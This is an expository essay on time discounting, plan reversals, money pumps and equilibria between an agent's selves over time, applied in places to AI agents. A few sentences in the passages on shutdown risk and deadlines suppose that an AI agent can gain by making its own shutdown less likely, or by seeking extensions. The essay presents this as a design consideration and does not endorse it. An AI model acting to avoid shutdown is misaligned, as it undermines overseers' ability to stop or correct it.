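| Evaluation date | Updates on survival: 100 on day 10 | Updates on survival: 115 on day 12 | Restarts the hyperbola: 100 on day 10 | Restarts the hyperbola: 115 on day 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 50.0 | 52.3 | 50.0 | 52.3 |
| Day 5 | 75.0 | 78.4 | 66.7 | 67.6 |
| Day 10 | 100.0 | 104.5 | 100.0 | 95.8 |

The updating agent keeps to its plan whatever its initial beliefs, because surviving only rescales the remaining weights. The same is true of the person in Drouhin's example who weights each year by the chance of living to see it. The agent behaves like one that applies a hyperbolic discount measured from day 0, and it has a good reason to start there, because that is when its exposure to the risk began.

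The agent that restarts its hyperbolic discount curve on day 10 acts as if it had forgotten surviving the first ten days. If it discounts because of risk, it reverses its plan by mistake, because it ignores the evidence that it survived. Restarting would make sense if the agent moved to a new job on day 10 and knew nothing about the risks there.

Dasgupta and Maskin correctly argue that Sozou's model can't explain why people reverse their plans. But they also say that the model predicts "just the opposite", because survival lowers the expected risk and so should make people even more willing to wait. In the example, the expected risk does fall, from 0.1 to 0.05, but the agent's ranking stays the same. The agent already allowed for this fall on day 0, because the choice between day 10 and day 12 matters only if it survives to day 10.

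Their own explanation is that rewards may arrive early. Suppose raspberries worth 100 are due to ripen on day 5 and blackberries worth 140 on day 10, and the bird can watch only one bush. Each crop has a 5% chance of ripening on each day before it is due, and crows arrive at a rate of 0.1 per day. On day 0 the raspberries are worth about 65 to the bird and the blackberries 70, so it watches the blackberries. If neither crop has ripened early, then on day 5 the raspberries are worth 100 and the blackberries 93, so the bird should switch to the raspberries.

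The bird has learned that the blackberries didn't ripen early, so this isn't a plan reversal. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution gave animals urges suited to such cases. The same urges could cause real inconsistency when the arrival dates are certain, as they often are in a laboratory.

### A deadline without impatience

Kosowsky's agent has no pure discounting and faces no risk of shutdown, but it has a fixed deadline. In the revised version of the paper, Kosowsky compares it to a funding agency that receives proposals at random times and must spend its budget by a set date. The agency sees how well each proposal fits its aims, then decides how much to spend on it and how much to save. Money left over at the deadline is useless, either because the budget lapses or because proposals stop coming.

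The simplest case is an agency with one grant to give. Suppose proposals arrive at an average rate of one per day, each proposal's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agency's satisfaction from funding a proposal equals that proposal's quality. Let V be the value of still holding the grant with s days left. The agency should fund a proposal only if its quality is above V.

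A new proposal is good enough with probability 1 − V, and funding it then gains (1 − V)/2 more on average than holding on to the grant. V therefore rises at a rate of (1 − V)²/2 per extra day before the deadline. Since V is 0 at the deadline, V = s/(s + 2) with s days left. The agency funds only proposals of quality above 0.83 with ten days left. The threshold falls to 0.5 with two days left, 0.33 with one day left, and 0 at the deadline. The agency becomes less selective because it has fewer chances left to find a better proposal.

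The deadline also affects how long the agency will wait for money. Suppose the agency's satisfaction is the amount it spends times the quality of a proposal, which is s/(s + 2) with s days left. It can have 10 units of money now or 11 a day later. With ten days left, the 10 is worth 8.3 and the 11 is worth 9.0, so the agency waits. With two days left, they are worth 5.0 and 3.7, so it takes the 10.

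If the deadline is day 10, the agency can, on day 0, prefer 11 on day 1 to 10 on day 0 but also prefer 10 on day 8 to 11 on day 9. This is a static reversal. There is no dynamic reversal, because the value of money arriving on a given date depends only on how long that leaves before the deadline, so the agency still prefers the 10 when day 8 arrives. Kosowsky notes that the static reversal is the opposite of what most experiments find, since human subjects tend to be more patient about distant pairs of rewards.

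An observer who mistook this for pure discounting would conclude that the agency's discount rate is about 2% a day with ten days left and 33% a day with two days left.

Expected wealth can also affect how an agent values a later payment. Gerber and Rohde (2013), in *Weighted Temporal Utility*, consider people who add a payment to whatever they already expect to have on the date it arrives. Someone who will be much richer next year should expect an extra 100 to matter less then. That person's preferences may violate stationarity, but they are consistent, and they are not irrational if the wealth forecast is right.

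### Discounting from noisy forecasts

An agent that doesn't discount may also look impatient because it can't see far ahead. In Gabaix and Laibson's *Myopia and Discounting* (2017), a perfectly patient agent has to estimate how much satisfaction each option will bring. Its forecast equals the true value plus a random error, and the variance of the error grows in proportion to the delay. The agent combines the forecast with its prior belief about options of that kind, which has a mean of μ. Its best estimate is

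estimate = μ + D(d) × (forecast − μ), where D(d) = 1/(1 + α × d).

Here α is the error variance at a delay of one day divided by the prior variance. The further off an option is, the less weight the agent gives its forecast and the closer its estimate stays to μ.

If μ is 0 and α is 0.2, the average estimates match the values that the hyperbolic agent with k = 0.2 gives its rewards. Individual forecasts vary, but when such agents compare a satisfaction of 100 on day 30 with one of 110 on day 31, they tend to favour the later option at first and then switch to the earlier one.

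The agent has no wish to bind itself to its earlier choice, because it expects its forecast on day 30 to be better than its forecast on day 0. It changes its mind because of new information, so this is not a plan reversal. Kosowsky describes another procrastinator that sees no reason to bind itself, a funding agency that thinks its interests are broad when they are narrow. It finds most proposals disappointing, blames bad luck, and keeps waiting for better ones.

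The apparent impatience in Gabaix and Laibson's model depends on the prior. If μ is 100 instead of 0, the estimates are 100 and 101.4 on day 0, and 100 and 108.3 on day 30, so the agent typically waits. An option worth 50 would look better to the agent from further away. Gabaix and Laibson argue that μ is often near 0, because good and bad events are both common and because an option's value should be net of what the agent gives up for it. This is plausible for many choices, but it needs checking in each case. The model also doesn't apply to an agent that knows its future rewards exactly.

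Some evidence favours limited foresight over a fixed taste for early rewards. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which monkeys seemed to discount by 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but very little in a foraging-like task with similar timing. A pure time preference shouldn't depend on how well the monkeys understand the task.

### Objections to the pure/impure distinction

A discount rate of zero may require too much sacrifice. Greaves reports the economist Kenneth Arrow's calculation that, under plausible-looking assumptions, a planner who weighed all generations equally would have people save over two thirds of their income. Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, shares this worry and defends a low but positive discount rate on well-being.

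Mintz-Woo's argument concerns risks that a model leaves out. Suppose economists are comparing two climate policies, and humanity might die out for some unrelated reason. If neither policy affects the chance of extinction, and the value of what follows extinction is the same under both, the cases where humanity dies out cancel in the comparison. That leaves the cases where the choice of policy still makes a difference, which become less likely over time. Mintz-Woo proposes weighting future well-being by the probability of these remaining cases. With a 10% chance of extinction by 2100 and much smaller chances of other events that would make the policies irrelevant, the discount rate is about 0.12% a year.

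Broome would call this pure discounting, since it applies to well-being itself. But as Mintz-Woo acknowledges, the discounting is justified by risk and not by the date, so it is impure in the sense that matters to the time neutralist. Mintz-Woo and Broome disagree mainly about how to account for the risk. Broome would list the possible futures with their probabilities and values. Mintz-Woo agrees that this is the ideal and that both methods should rank policies the same way, but prefers a discount rate because the planner then doesn't have to put a value on extinction.

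A discount factor can stand in for a risk only if the agent's choices don't affect that risk. If an AI agent's designer replaces a 5% daily risk of shutdown with a daily discount factor of 0.95, the agent will overlook the benefit of actions that make shutdown less likely. This may be a defect or an advantage, depending on what the designer wants.

Greene and Callender disagree about whether the neutralist's argument applies to real people. Callender argues that pure time preferences don't exist, because everyone's preferences about time also reflect things like ageing and the prospect of death. An argument against pure time preferences would then concern only imaginary people. Greene replies that a bad reason stays bad when it is mixed with good ones. If someone chooses a fish and chip shop because it is more likely to give them food poisoning, that is still a bad reason even if they also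 choose it because it is cheap. Likewise, someone who takes one cookie now partly because it is more certain and partly because it is nearer in time still gives weight to nearness.

Greene therefore thinks the debate depends on whether we can criticise what a person prefers, and not only how their preferences fit together. If we can, the right standard is no discounting. If we can't, Greene sees no good reason to forbid any kind of discounting, including the kind that leads to plan reversals. Discounting at a constant rate is not the standard in either case.

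Greene's reply to Callender is convincing, but the case for neutrality is about what makes a person's life go well. An AI agent's objective need not concern its own well-being. If its task is to maximise a sum of rewards with extra weight on Friday, choosing a smaller reward on Friday doesn't make things worse by the standard of its objective. The charge of arbitrariness then applies to whoever chose the weights, and they may have a good reason for them.

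### Deadlines in the world and deadlines in the preferences

The same choices can come from a deadline in the world or a deadline in an agent's preferences. Suppose an auction closes at 17:00 on Friday. One agent gives full weight to rewards on every date but knows that a late bid earns nothing. Another agent's weights drop to 0 at 17:00 on Friday, whatever happens at the auction. The two agents make the same bids as long as the closing time doesn't change.

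If the auctioneer announces on Thursday that bidding will stay open until Monday, the auction agent may spend the weekend improving its bid, while the Friday agent still bids by Friday. Both are consistent, since the auction agent has learned something new and the Friday agent's weights haven't changed.

In Kosowsky's model, an agency with one grant and one day left funds any proposal with a quality above 0.33. If the deadline moves three days later, the agency has four days left and its threshold rises to 0.67. An agency whose preferences contained the original deadline would keep its threshold at 0.33.

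The other explanations of impatience also predict different behavior when circumstances change. If an agent discounts by 5% a day only because of a risk of shutdown, it should stop discounting when it learns that the risk is gone. If it discounts because its forecasts are noisy, better forecasts should make it more patient. An agent with a pure discount rate of 5% a day would keep discounting in both cases.

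Agents also differ in what they have reason to change. The auction agent could gain by persuading the auctioneer to allow more time, and an agent that discounts because of shutdown risk can gain by making shutdown less likely. The Friday agent, however, gives no weight to anything it could earn over the weekend. A designer who expects deadlines to move and wants the agent to adapt should therefore put them in the agent's model of the world, while one who doesn't want the agent to seek extensions has a reason to put the deadline in the agent's objective.

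## Whether a change of plan is a fault

On nearly all the views described so far, abandoning a plan is a fault, though the views disagree about how an agent should weigh time. The theorems of Strotz, Halevy, and Lattimore and Hutter establish which agents keep to their plans, but they do not establish that an agent should. The usual argument that it should is that someone can lead an inconsistent agent through a series of trades that leaves it with less money and nothing in return. Philosophers and economists call such a series a money pump or, especially when the trades are bets, a Dutch book.

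### Two fees for nothing

Suppose the hyperbolic agent with k = 0.2 owns a claim to 100 on day 30. On day 0, a trader offers to swap it for a claim to 110 on day 31, for a fee of 0.5. The agent accepts because it currently prefers the 110. On day 30, the trader offers to swap the claims back for another 0.5. By then the agent prefers the 100, so it accepts again. It ends up with its original claim, having paid 1 in fees.

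The table shows how three agents value these offers, after subtracting the fee for each swap.

| Agent | Day 0: keep the 100 | Day 0: swap for the 110 | Day 30: keep the 110 | Day 30: swap back | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola counted from the present | 14.3 | 14.8 | 91.7 | 99.5 | 100, less two fees |
| Hyperbola counted from day 0 | 14.3 | 14.8 | 15.3 | 14.2 | 110, less one fee |
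| Constant rate, factor 0.95 a day | 21.5 | 21.9 | 104.5 | 99.5 | 110, less one fee |

The agent that counts from day 0 makes the first trade but refuses the second. On day 30 it still considers the 110 to be worth 106.9 on that day, so the trader would have to pay the agent at least 6.9 to swap back. Fixed-date agents in general accept only trades that raise the value of their holdings according to one unchanging list of weights, so no series of trades can leave them with less on some dates without giving them more on any other.

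The trader could charge the inconsistent agent almost 1 on day 0 and 8.3 on day 30. The agent with a 24-hour rolling horizon could lose an even larger share of its reward. If it were due a reward of 10 at 10:00 on Friday, it would sell that reward for 0.01 at noon on Wednesday, because the reward is outside its window. At noon on Thursday it would pay 9 to get it back.

Other people can also profit from trading with a consistent agent. An exponential agent with a daily discount factor of 0.9 values 110 due tomorrow at 99 today, so it will sell that payment for 100 today, and a patient trader would gain by buying it. But the agent gets the earlier payment it wanted, whereas the victim of a money pump gets nothing in return.

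### Reversals caused by new information

An agent can also pay both fees without being inconsistent. It might swap the 100 for the 110, then learn that it needs 100 on day 30 to repair a machine, and pay to swap back.

The two cases differ in what the trader could have known on day 0. *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* (Rabinowicz 2014) describes a money pump as a scheme in which the exploiter need not know anything that the agent doesn't. A trader who knows the hyperbolic agent's discount function can count on both fees from the start, but a trader dealing with the other agent can only hope that the machine breaks.

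Callender discusses a field study in rural Nigeria by Janssens, Kramer and Swart, in which 43.4% of the subjects made dynamically inconsistent choices. Those who were inconsistent despite having stationary preferences were more likely to be short of cash. Callender notes that they had suffered unexpected falls in income, so their changes of mind may have been sensible.

Callender makes a similar point about the marshmallow experiments, in which a child can have a small treat now or a better one when the experimenter returns. The experimenter doesn't say when that will be, so a child who waits and then gives up may have reasonably concluded that the wait will be long.

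### Whether the trades are made by different selves

One reply to the money-pump argument is that the agents on day 0 and day 30 want different things, so we should judge them separately. If two flatmates share a bank account and take turns paying an engineer to reset the thermostat to the temperature each prefers, the account shrinks, but neither flatmate is irrational.

This does show that an agent can lose money without choosing badly by its preferences on either date. But on both dates, the agent would rather have kept the 100 than have the 100 less two fees. Both selves are worse off, just as both flatmates are when they don't agree on a temperature. The fault is in how the choices fit together, and it remains even if we count the selves separately.

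For people, the reply raises the question of how far someone remains the same person over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that inconsistency may be inevitable for someone so fragmented that they have no lasting concerns. This question matters much less for an AI agent that manages a user's money, because the user pays both fees whether or not the agent counts as the same agent throughout.

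### Whether foresight prevents the loss

Another reply is that an agent that foresees its change of mind can decline the first trade. On day 0, it would realise that if it pays to swap the 100 for the 110, it will later pay to swap back. It would end up with the 100 either way, but trading would add two fees, so it keeps what it has.

Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, gives an example in which foresight makes this difference. A quasi-hyperbolic agent with β = 1/2 and δ = 1 has 3, 2 and 1 units to consume on three successive days, and its satisfaction each day is the logarithm of the amount it consumes. A trader offers it 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46 instead. A naive agent, which expects to weigh the second and third days equally on the second day, is just willing to accept. But on the second day it gives the third only half weight, so it will exchange the remaining 1.46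 and 1.46 for 1.84 and 0.92. It then has less on every day than it started with. A sophisticated agent predicts this second exchange and gives the trader no chance to profit.

Foresight works in these cases because refusing the first trade also makes the second one unattractive. Rabinowicz shows that foresight can fail against a trader who keeps coming back. His agent has cyclic preferences: it prefers y to x, z to y, and x to z. It starts with x and can make at most three trades, paying a small fee for each.

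If the trader leaves after the first refusal, an agent with foresight trades once and then stops. But suppose the trader makes an offer at all three stages, whatever the agent did before. The agent will accept the last offer regardless of what it holds by then. At each earlier stage, it can predict that trading will leave it better off, by its own preferences, than refusing. It therefore trades every time and ends up with x again, less three fees. (Rabinowicz later developed another version with a co-author, in Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*.)

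The hyperbolic agent has no cycle in its preferences on any one date, but a persistent trader can still exploit it. Suppose it is due to receive 200 on day 30 and 200 on day 31. It will get two offers, each for a fee of 0.5:

- on day 0, to give up 100 of the day 30 payment for an extra 110 on day 31;
- on day 30, to give up 110 of the day 31 payment for an extra 100 immediately.

The agent knows on day 0 that it will accept the second offer whether or not it accepts the first. If it refuses the first, it will end up with 300 on day 30 and 90 on day 31, which it values on day 0 at 55.4 before fees. If it accepts the first, the trades will cancel out and leave it with 200 on each day, which it values at 56.3. The gain is more than the fee of 0.5, so the agent accepts both offers even though it knows they will cancel out.

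Rabinowicz argues that money pumps work only on agents that make their decisions one at a time. If the hyperbolic agent could settle both trades on day 0, it would accept the first and refuse the second. He therefore takes these arguments to show only that an agent should have consistent preferences if it is going to decide as it goes along. This advice applies as much to software that makes a new plan at every step as it does to people, but software that chooses a policy once and then carries it out doesn't need it.

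### Whether exploiters are common

Callender doubts that being exploitable in principle makes someone irrational. An exploiter has to know that a person will change their mind and at what prices, and few people ever meet one. The inconsistency may also be so small that nobody makes an offer that exposes it.

Competition between traders also offers some protection. Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove in *Safety in Markets* that no consumer with preferences separable over time falls victim to a Dutch book in a competitive market. In Laibson's example, competition gives the naive agent better prices. The agent exchanges 3, 2 and 1 for 3, 1.5 and 1.5, then trades back to 3, 2 and 1 on the second day.

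But an agent can do badly without being exploited. If Laibson's agent starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 for the three days, trading in a competitive market again leads it to 3, 2 and 1. The total is the same, but the agent would have been better off not trading, according to its preferences on each day. This happens even if the agent is sophisticated.

Lattimore and Hutter's agent with a rolling horizon lost everything by always planning to stop one step later, with no trader involved. Since an ordinary task can have the same effect, designers of AI agents can't take much comfort in clever exploiters being rare. Exploiters may also find an AI agent easier to study than a person, because anyone with a copy of it could set the clock to different dates and see what it would pay on each.

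### Which preference is wrong

A money pump doesn't show which of the agent's preferences it should change. The hyperbolic agent would be safe if it preferred the 110 on both dates or the 100 on both dates. The argument therefore doesn't support the usual account, in which the agent gives in to temptation on day 30, because the preference on day 0 could equally be the mistaken one.

This reply limits what the argument proves without refuting it. If a witness gives two incompatible accounts of an accident, we know that something is wrong with the testimony even if we can't tell which account is false.

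Greene questions whether preferences on different dates are incompatible in this way. He describes someone who chooses two cookies in eight days over one in seven. On day 7 they wish they had chosen the one, and on day 8 they are glad they didn't. They never hold contradictory preferences at the same time. Greene also asks why one agent must always discount at the same rate if different agents may discount at different rates. He thinks economists who disliked discounting, but didn't want to criticise what people prefer, stretched the idea of consistency too far.

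Greene is right that a plan reversal isn't a contradiction. But an agent that reverses its plans can end up with less than it could have had, judged by its own standards on every date. Whether or not we call that irrational, it is a good practical reason not to build such an agent.

### Ahmed on connections to one's future self

The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested a reason for people to care less about their distant future. He thought that part of what matters to someone about their future self is how many psychological connections they have with it, such as lasting memories, beliefs and character traits. These connections weaken over time, so concern for one's future can reasonably weaken too.

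The philosopher Arif Ahmed argues against this kind of discounting, although Callender cites him as defending it. Ahmed objects that it makes people exploitable, because some connections fade faster than others.

Suppose memories and character traits each make up half of Alice's connections to her future self. She loses 50% of her current memories and 20% of her current traits per day. Her connectedness is then 0.65 after one day, 0.445 after two and 0.319 after three. If she weights her future well-being by these numbers, a reward on day 2 gets 68% of the weight of the same reward on day 1, and a reward on day 3 gets 72% of the weight of one on day 2. The decline slows because traits, which last longer than memories, make up most of the remaining connections.

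If Alice applies these weights afresh each day, she will reverse some of her plans. On Monday she prefers 143 units of well-being on Thursday to 100 on Wednesday, because the 143 is equivalent to 102 on Wednesday. On Tuesday the 143 is equivalent to only 98 on Wednesday, so she prefers the 100.

Ahmed uses more extreme numbers to show how someone could exploit this. On Monday, Alice values one unit of well-being on Thursday as much as 0.8 units on Wednesday. On Tuesday, she values it only as much as 0.2 units on Wednesday. She starts with 60 units on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday.

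1. On Monday she gives up 20 units on Wednesday for 30 on Thursday, which leaves her with 40 and 90.
2. On Tuesday she gives up 40 units on Thursday for 10 on Wednesday, which leaves her with 50 and 50.

Alice has lost 10 units on each day. No money is involved, so she can't make up the loss by saving or borrowing.

Alice's discount function resembles that of Sozou's agent, which keeps to its plans because it learns from surviving that its risk of shutdown is probably low. Alice learns nothing comparable, because she forms new memories every day and so on Tuesday again has many connections that will soon fade.

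She could avoid reversals by using a hyperbolic discount function that counts time from a fixed date. Ahmed accepts that this would protect her from exploitation, but asks why her age should affect how much she cares about next week. Parfit's reason doesn't support letting age matter in this way either, since her connections to herself a week ahead may be just as strong this year as they were last year.

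A defender of Parfit might reply that nobody knows how fast their own connections fade. Ahmed answers that Alice only has to know that some kinds of connection last longer than others, which is obvious to most people.

The argument shows that Parfit's reason for discounting leads to consistent preferences only in special cases, such as when all connections fade at the same rate, but not that Parfit was wrong about what matters. Ahmed says only that exploitable preferences are arguably irrational, and someone who finds Parfit convincing could accept the risk of being exploited.

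Parfit's reason concerns persons, but Ahmed's mathematics applies more widely. An AI agent might weight future rewards by how much of its present memory and code will still be in use. If its memory changes faster than its code, and it recalculates the weights from the present each time it plans, it will have the same problem as Alice.

### Callender's defence of changing one's mind

Callender argues that non-exponential discounting is often rational, partly because consistency demands too much of people. People's tastes change, and they learn and forget things. If someone bought a bright orange car because they had wanted one ten years earlier, we would find them strange rather than rational.

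One response is that a person's deeper preferences may stay the same. Callender used to like coffee ice cream best and now likes chocolate, but may always have wanted whichever flavour would be most enjoyable at the time. Callender objects that we could find a constant preference of this kind behind any behaviour, which makes the claim untestable. This is a serious problem for economists, who mostly observe people's choices, but less serious when the agent is an AI with an explicitly programmed objective, because its designer can check whether the objective has changed.

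Callender also points out that steep hyperbolic discounting may be the best policy for people whose lives are dangerous and uncertain. If meals are scarce and early death is common, it makes sense to take what is available now. Callender compares time with space, where nobody expects a single rate of discounting. People care how far they live from a rubbish dump or a hiking trail for many reasons, including roads, noise and smells.

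These are good reasons to reject a constant discount rate as a universal standard, but they mostly don't justify plan reversals. Someone who faces an uncertain danger can still keep to their plans, as Sozou's agent does. The person who no longer wants an orange car has acquired new tastes, but the hyperbolic agent on day 30 has learned nothing and has the same tastes as before. It reverses its plan because it still favours whatever is closest to the present. Callender's main defence of such an agent is that it probably won't meet an exploiter.

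Callender also accepts that consistency is a reasonable standard in some cases. Someone who sets an alarm for work will be much the same person eight hours later and will still want an income, so sticking to the plan makes sense. An AI agent that spends an afternoon on a task with a fixed objective is in a similar position.

### Lowry and Peterson on harmless time preferences

Lowry and Peterson (2016), in *Pure Time Preference*, defend their 2011 argument that pure time preference is sometimes permissible. Suppose you can go to the opera this month or next month, both evenings would be equally good, and you feel like going this month. The date gives you no reason for or against preferring this month, and you have to choose one.

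Johansson and Rosenqvist object that if two options are equally valuable, you have a reason to be indifferent between them. Lowry and Peterson reply that the two values cancel out. You then have no reason to prefer either option, but it doesn't follow that you have a reason to be indifferent.

This seems right, but it applies only when the options are equally good. It doesn't justify giving up a second cookie to have the first one sooner, since those options aren't equally good, or paying a fee to change the date of the opera, since the fee makes one option worse.

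Ties also arise for AI agents. A scheduling program with two equally good times for a task has to pick one, and always picking the earlier time does no harm. But if the program always breaks ties in favour of tomorrow, on Monday it schedules the task for Tuesday, on Tuesday it moves it to Wednesday, and it never does the task. Its preference on any one day is no more at fault than the opera-goer's. If it broke ties in favour of a particular date, such as this Tuesday, it would do the task then.

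## What an agent does when it foresees its own changes of plan

The scheduling program that moves its task to tomorrow every day doesn't foresee that it will move the task again. Strotz described three ways an agent can handle inconsistent preferences, and *Who Are I* (He and Zhou, 2021) defines them formally. A naive agent ignores future changes in its preferences. At every step it finds the best plan by its current weights, takes the plan's first action, and then plans again. A committed agent finds the best plan once and binds itself to it. A sophisticated agent can't bind itself, so it predicts what its later selves will do and chooses the best action given that prediction.

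### Three agents and one exit

Lattimore and Hutter give a small problem in which the three agents all behave differently. At step 1, the agent gives weights of 2, 1 and 2 to rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3. At step 2, it gives weights of 3 and 1 to rewards at steps 2 and 3. At step 1, it can exit with a reward of 4 or continue with a reward of 1. If it continues, it can take either 3 at step 2, or 1 at step 2 and another 3 at step 3.

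| Path | Rewards | Value at step 1 | Value at step 2 of what remains | Agent that takes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go on, then wait for the last reward | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 | committed |
| Exit | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 | sophisticated |
| Go on, then take the 3 | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 | naive |

The naive agent continues because it expects to follow the path worth 9. At step 2 its weights have changed, so it takes the 3 and ends up on the path it valued least at step 1. The sophisticated agent foresees this change and knows that continuing will bring it 5 rather than 9, so it exits for 8.

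The power to commit is therefore worth 1 to the sophisticated agent at step 1. Since a reward at step 1 has a weight of 2, the agent would sacrifice at most half a unit of that reward for a device that bound its later self. The naive agent would sacrifice nothing for the same device, because it already expects to get 9.

However, the naive agent's path is the best of the three and the exit is the worst under the step 2 weights. He and Zhou think it may not be meaningful to call any of the three types superior, because there is no common standard for comparing them.

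Foresight can even leave an agent worse off, judged by the weights it has at the start. Suppose an agent can collect one reward, which is 10 at step 1, 16 at step 2, 26 at step 3 or 42 at step 4. The agent is quasi-hyperbolic with β = 1/2 and δ = 1, so it halves every reward that isn't immediate. If it is naive, it waits twice, expecting to collect the 42, but takes the 26 at step 3 because the 42 is then worth only 21 to it. If it is sophisticated, it foresees that it would take the 26 at step 3, so at step 2 it would take the 16, which is more than half of 26. At step 1 it therefore takes the 10, which is more than half of 16. Yet at step 1 it values the 26 at 13, so it would have done better to be naive. He and Zhou credit the general result, that sophisticated agents can take a reward too early, to a 1999 paper by O'Donoghue and Rabin.

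### The game between selves

A sophisticated agent treats its later selves as the other players in a game. Each self controls the action at one step and tries to maximise the remaining rewards, which it weights in its own way. A policy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if no self, in any situation, could do better by changing its action while the others follow the policy. An agent that adopts such a policy therefore has no reason to deviate from it at any step.

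If there is a last step, the agent can find an equilibrium by backward induction. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (Huang and Nguyen-Huu, 2015) describes a smoker who would suffer about 65% more from quitting with each year they wait, and would suffer most if they never quit and died painfully. The smoker discounts future suffering hyperbolically, with k = 1.

Suppose this smoker has eleven years to live and can quit once a year. Quitting a year from now is 1.65 times as bad as quitting today, but the smoker gives it half the weight, so it seems only 0.82 times as bad. Quitting in two years seems 0.91 times as bad, and quitting in three years seems 1.12 times as bad. The smoker would therefore rather quit in one or two years than today, but would rather quit today than in three years.

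- The naive smoker always plans to quit next year, never does, and at the end pays 245 times the original cost.
- The committed smoker quits after one year, at 1.65 times the original cost.
- The sophisticated smoker works backwards. In years 9 and 10 they would wait for the end, which is near. In year 8 the end is three years off, so they would quit. In years 6 and 7 they would wait for year 8, and in year 5 they would quit. By the same reasoning they would quit in year 2, and they would wait for it in years 0 and 1. They quit after two years, at 2.72 times the original cost.

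The smoker can also reach the equilibrium by repeated reasoning. They start from the naive policy of waiting until the end and ask what each self should do if all the others follow it. Every self up to year 8 should quit immediately. But if all the others will quit immediately, most selves should wait a year. After six rounds, the policy settles on the equilibrium of quitting in years 2, 5, 8 and 11. Huang and Nguyen-Huu prove that, under some conditions, such reasoning turns a naive policy into an equilibrium even when there is no last year to work back from.

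### Too many equilibria, or none

Backward induction starts from the last step, so it can't be used on a problem that has none. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium still exists if the agent has finitely many actions and observations and the value of what remains after step t approaches zero as t grows. Their proof cuts the problem off after one step, then after two, and so on, and takes an equilibrium of each shortened problem. Since there are finitely many actions, infinitely many of these equilibria must match at step 1. Infinitely many of those must also match at step 2, and continuing in this way defines a policy for every step. If some self could gain by deviating from this policy, it could also gain in a shortened problem with a distant enough cut-off, because the rewards beyond the cut-off would be worth less than the gain. No self can gain in the shortened problems, since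 their policies are equilibria, so the policy for the full problem is an equilibrium too.

There may be several equilibria, though. The agent with a two-step rolling horizon, which earns t/(t + 1) for stopping at step t and never stops if it is naive, has exactly two. In one it stops at any odd step it reaches, and in the other at any even step. Each is an equilibrium because a self that expects the next one to stop prefers to wait for the slightly larger reward. A self that expects the next one to wait stops now, because any later reward would fall outside its window. The agent earns 1/2 in the first equilibrium, where it stops at step 1, and 2/3 in the second, where it stops at step 2.

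Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the agent should choose the even steps, because the self at step 1 makes the choice and prefers 2/3. But at step 2 the agent prefers to switch to the odd steps and collect 3/4 at step 3. If every self may choose the equilibrium again, the sophisticated agent never stops either. Lattimore and Hutter see the lack of a unique answer as another reason to give an agent consistent weights.

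Setting a last step determines what the agent does, but in a way that no designer would want. If the agent must stop by step 10, it works backwards and finds that it would stop at every even step, so it earns 2/3. If it must stop by step 11, it would stop at every odd step, so it earns 1/2. Moving the last step from 10 to 11 therefore changes what the agent does at the beginning, even though the agent gives no weight to anything more than one step away.

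Hyperbolic agents have less trouble. Huang and Zhou (2017), in *The Optimal Equilibrium for Time-Inconsistent Stopping Problems*, study agents whose impatience decreases with delay, which they express as D(a) × D(b) ≤ D(a + b) for all delays a and b. They prove that, under some technical conditions, such an agent's stopping problem has an equilibrium that is at least as good as any other for every self. Hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic agents satisfy this inequality, but the two-step rolling horizon violates it because D(1) × D(1) is 1 while D(2) is 0.

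An equilibrium may also fail to exist if the agent can't see the clock and has to do the same thing whenever it is in the same situation. In a case adapted from Huang and Zhou, a prize starts at 1 and at every step has an even chance of growing to 2 and staying there. The agent gives a weight of 3/4 to the next step, 1/5 to the one after that, and 0 to later steps.

- If its later selves would take a prize of 1, waiting is worth 3/4 × 1.5 = 1.125, so it should wait.
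- If its later selves would hold out for 2, waiting is worth 0.75 + 0.10 = 0.85, so it should take the 1.

Neither rule is an equilibrium, and repeated reasoning alternates between them. Tossing a coin does give an equilibrium. If each later self takes a prize of 1 with probability 1/2, waiting is worth exactly 1, so the agent has no reason to deviate. Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes*, prove that a randomised equilibrium exists for very general discount functions when there are finitely many states. They point out that an exponential agent never needs to randomise in this way. An agent with a clock doesn't have to randomise here either, since it can take the 1 at even steps and wait at odd ones.

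In *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, Cao and Wang (2026) extend the existence result to infinitely many states and to rewards without an upper limit. They also study an algorithm for repeated reasoning in which the agent gets a small bonus for randomising. They prove that the algorithm converges quickly if the agent discounts the future steeply enough. With weaker discounting, it can end up alternating forever between two policies, even when only one equilibrium exists.

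### Discount factors that change as the agent goes along

An agent's selves at different times can disagree even if each of them discounts exponentially. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) considers an agent that applies one constant discount factor to the whole future at each step, but the factor can change from step to step. In the paper's example, the factor falls from 0.95 at step 0 to 0.75 at step 1, so the agent gives up its plan to wait for a reward of 110 at step 4 and prefers 100 at step 3. The agent whose daily factor fell from 0.95 to 0.9 reversed its plan in the same way.

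Chen and Allen's varying discount factors don't cause this problem, because each factor is tied to a particular date. For example, all their agent's selves agree on how much to discount between steps 3 and 4.

Gan and colleagues treat the agent at each step as a separate player and look for an equilibrium. In one case, the agent's discount factor is 0.1 at step 0 and 0.8 afterward. If the factor stayed at 0.1, the agent would remain in its starting state and collect the reward there at every step. But its more patient later selves would leave that state by a move that gives no reward at first. The agent foresees this, so at step 0 it takes an immediate reward of 4 and moves to a state that gives a reward of 3 at every later step.

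An agent can construct an equilibrium when its discount factor approaches a limit. Two policies whose values differ at some discount factor can have equal values at only finitely many factors, because the difference between their values is a ratio of two polynomials in the factor. Unless the limit is one of those factors, all the selves after some step T agree on a policy, so the agent can fix that policy from T onwards and work backwards to step 0. If the limit is one of those factors, the agent can still find a policy from which no self could gain more than a tiny amount by deviating.

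Gan and colleagues prove that computing how an equilibrium begins is EXPTIME-hard, so in the worst case the computing time grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description. This holds even for an agent that keeps one discount factor until step T and then cares only about immediate rewards. An agent with a constant discount factor and no last step can find its best policy in polynomial time.

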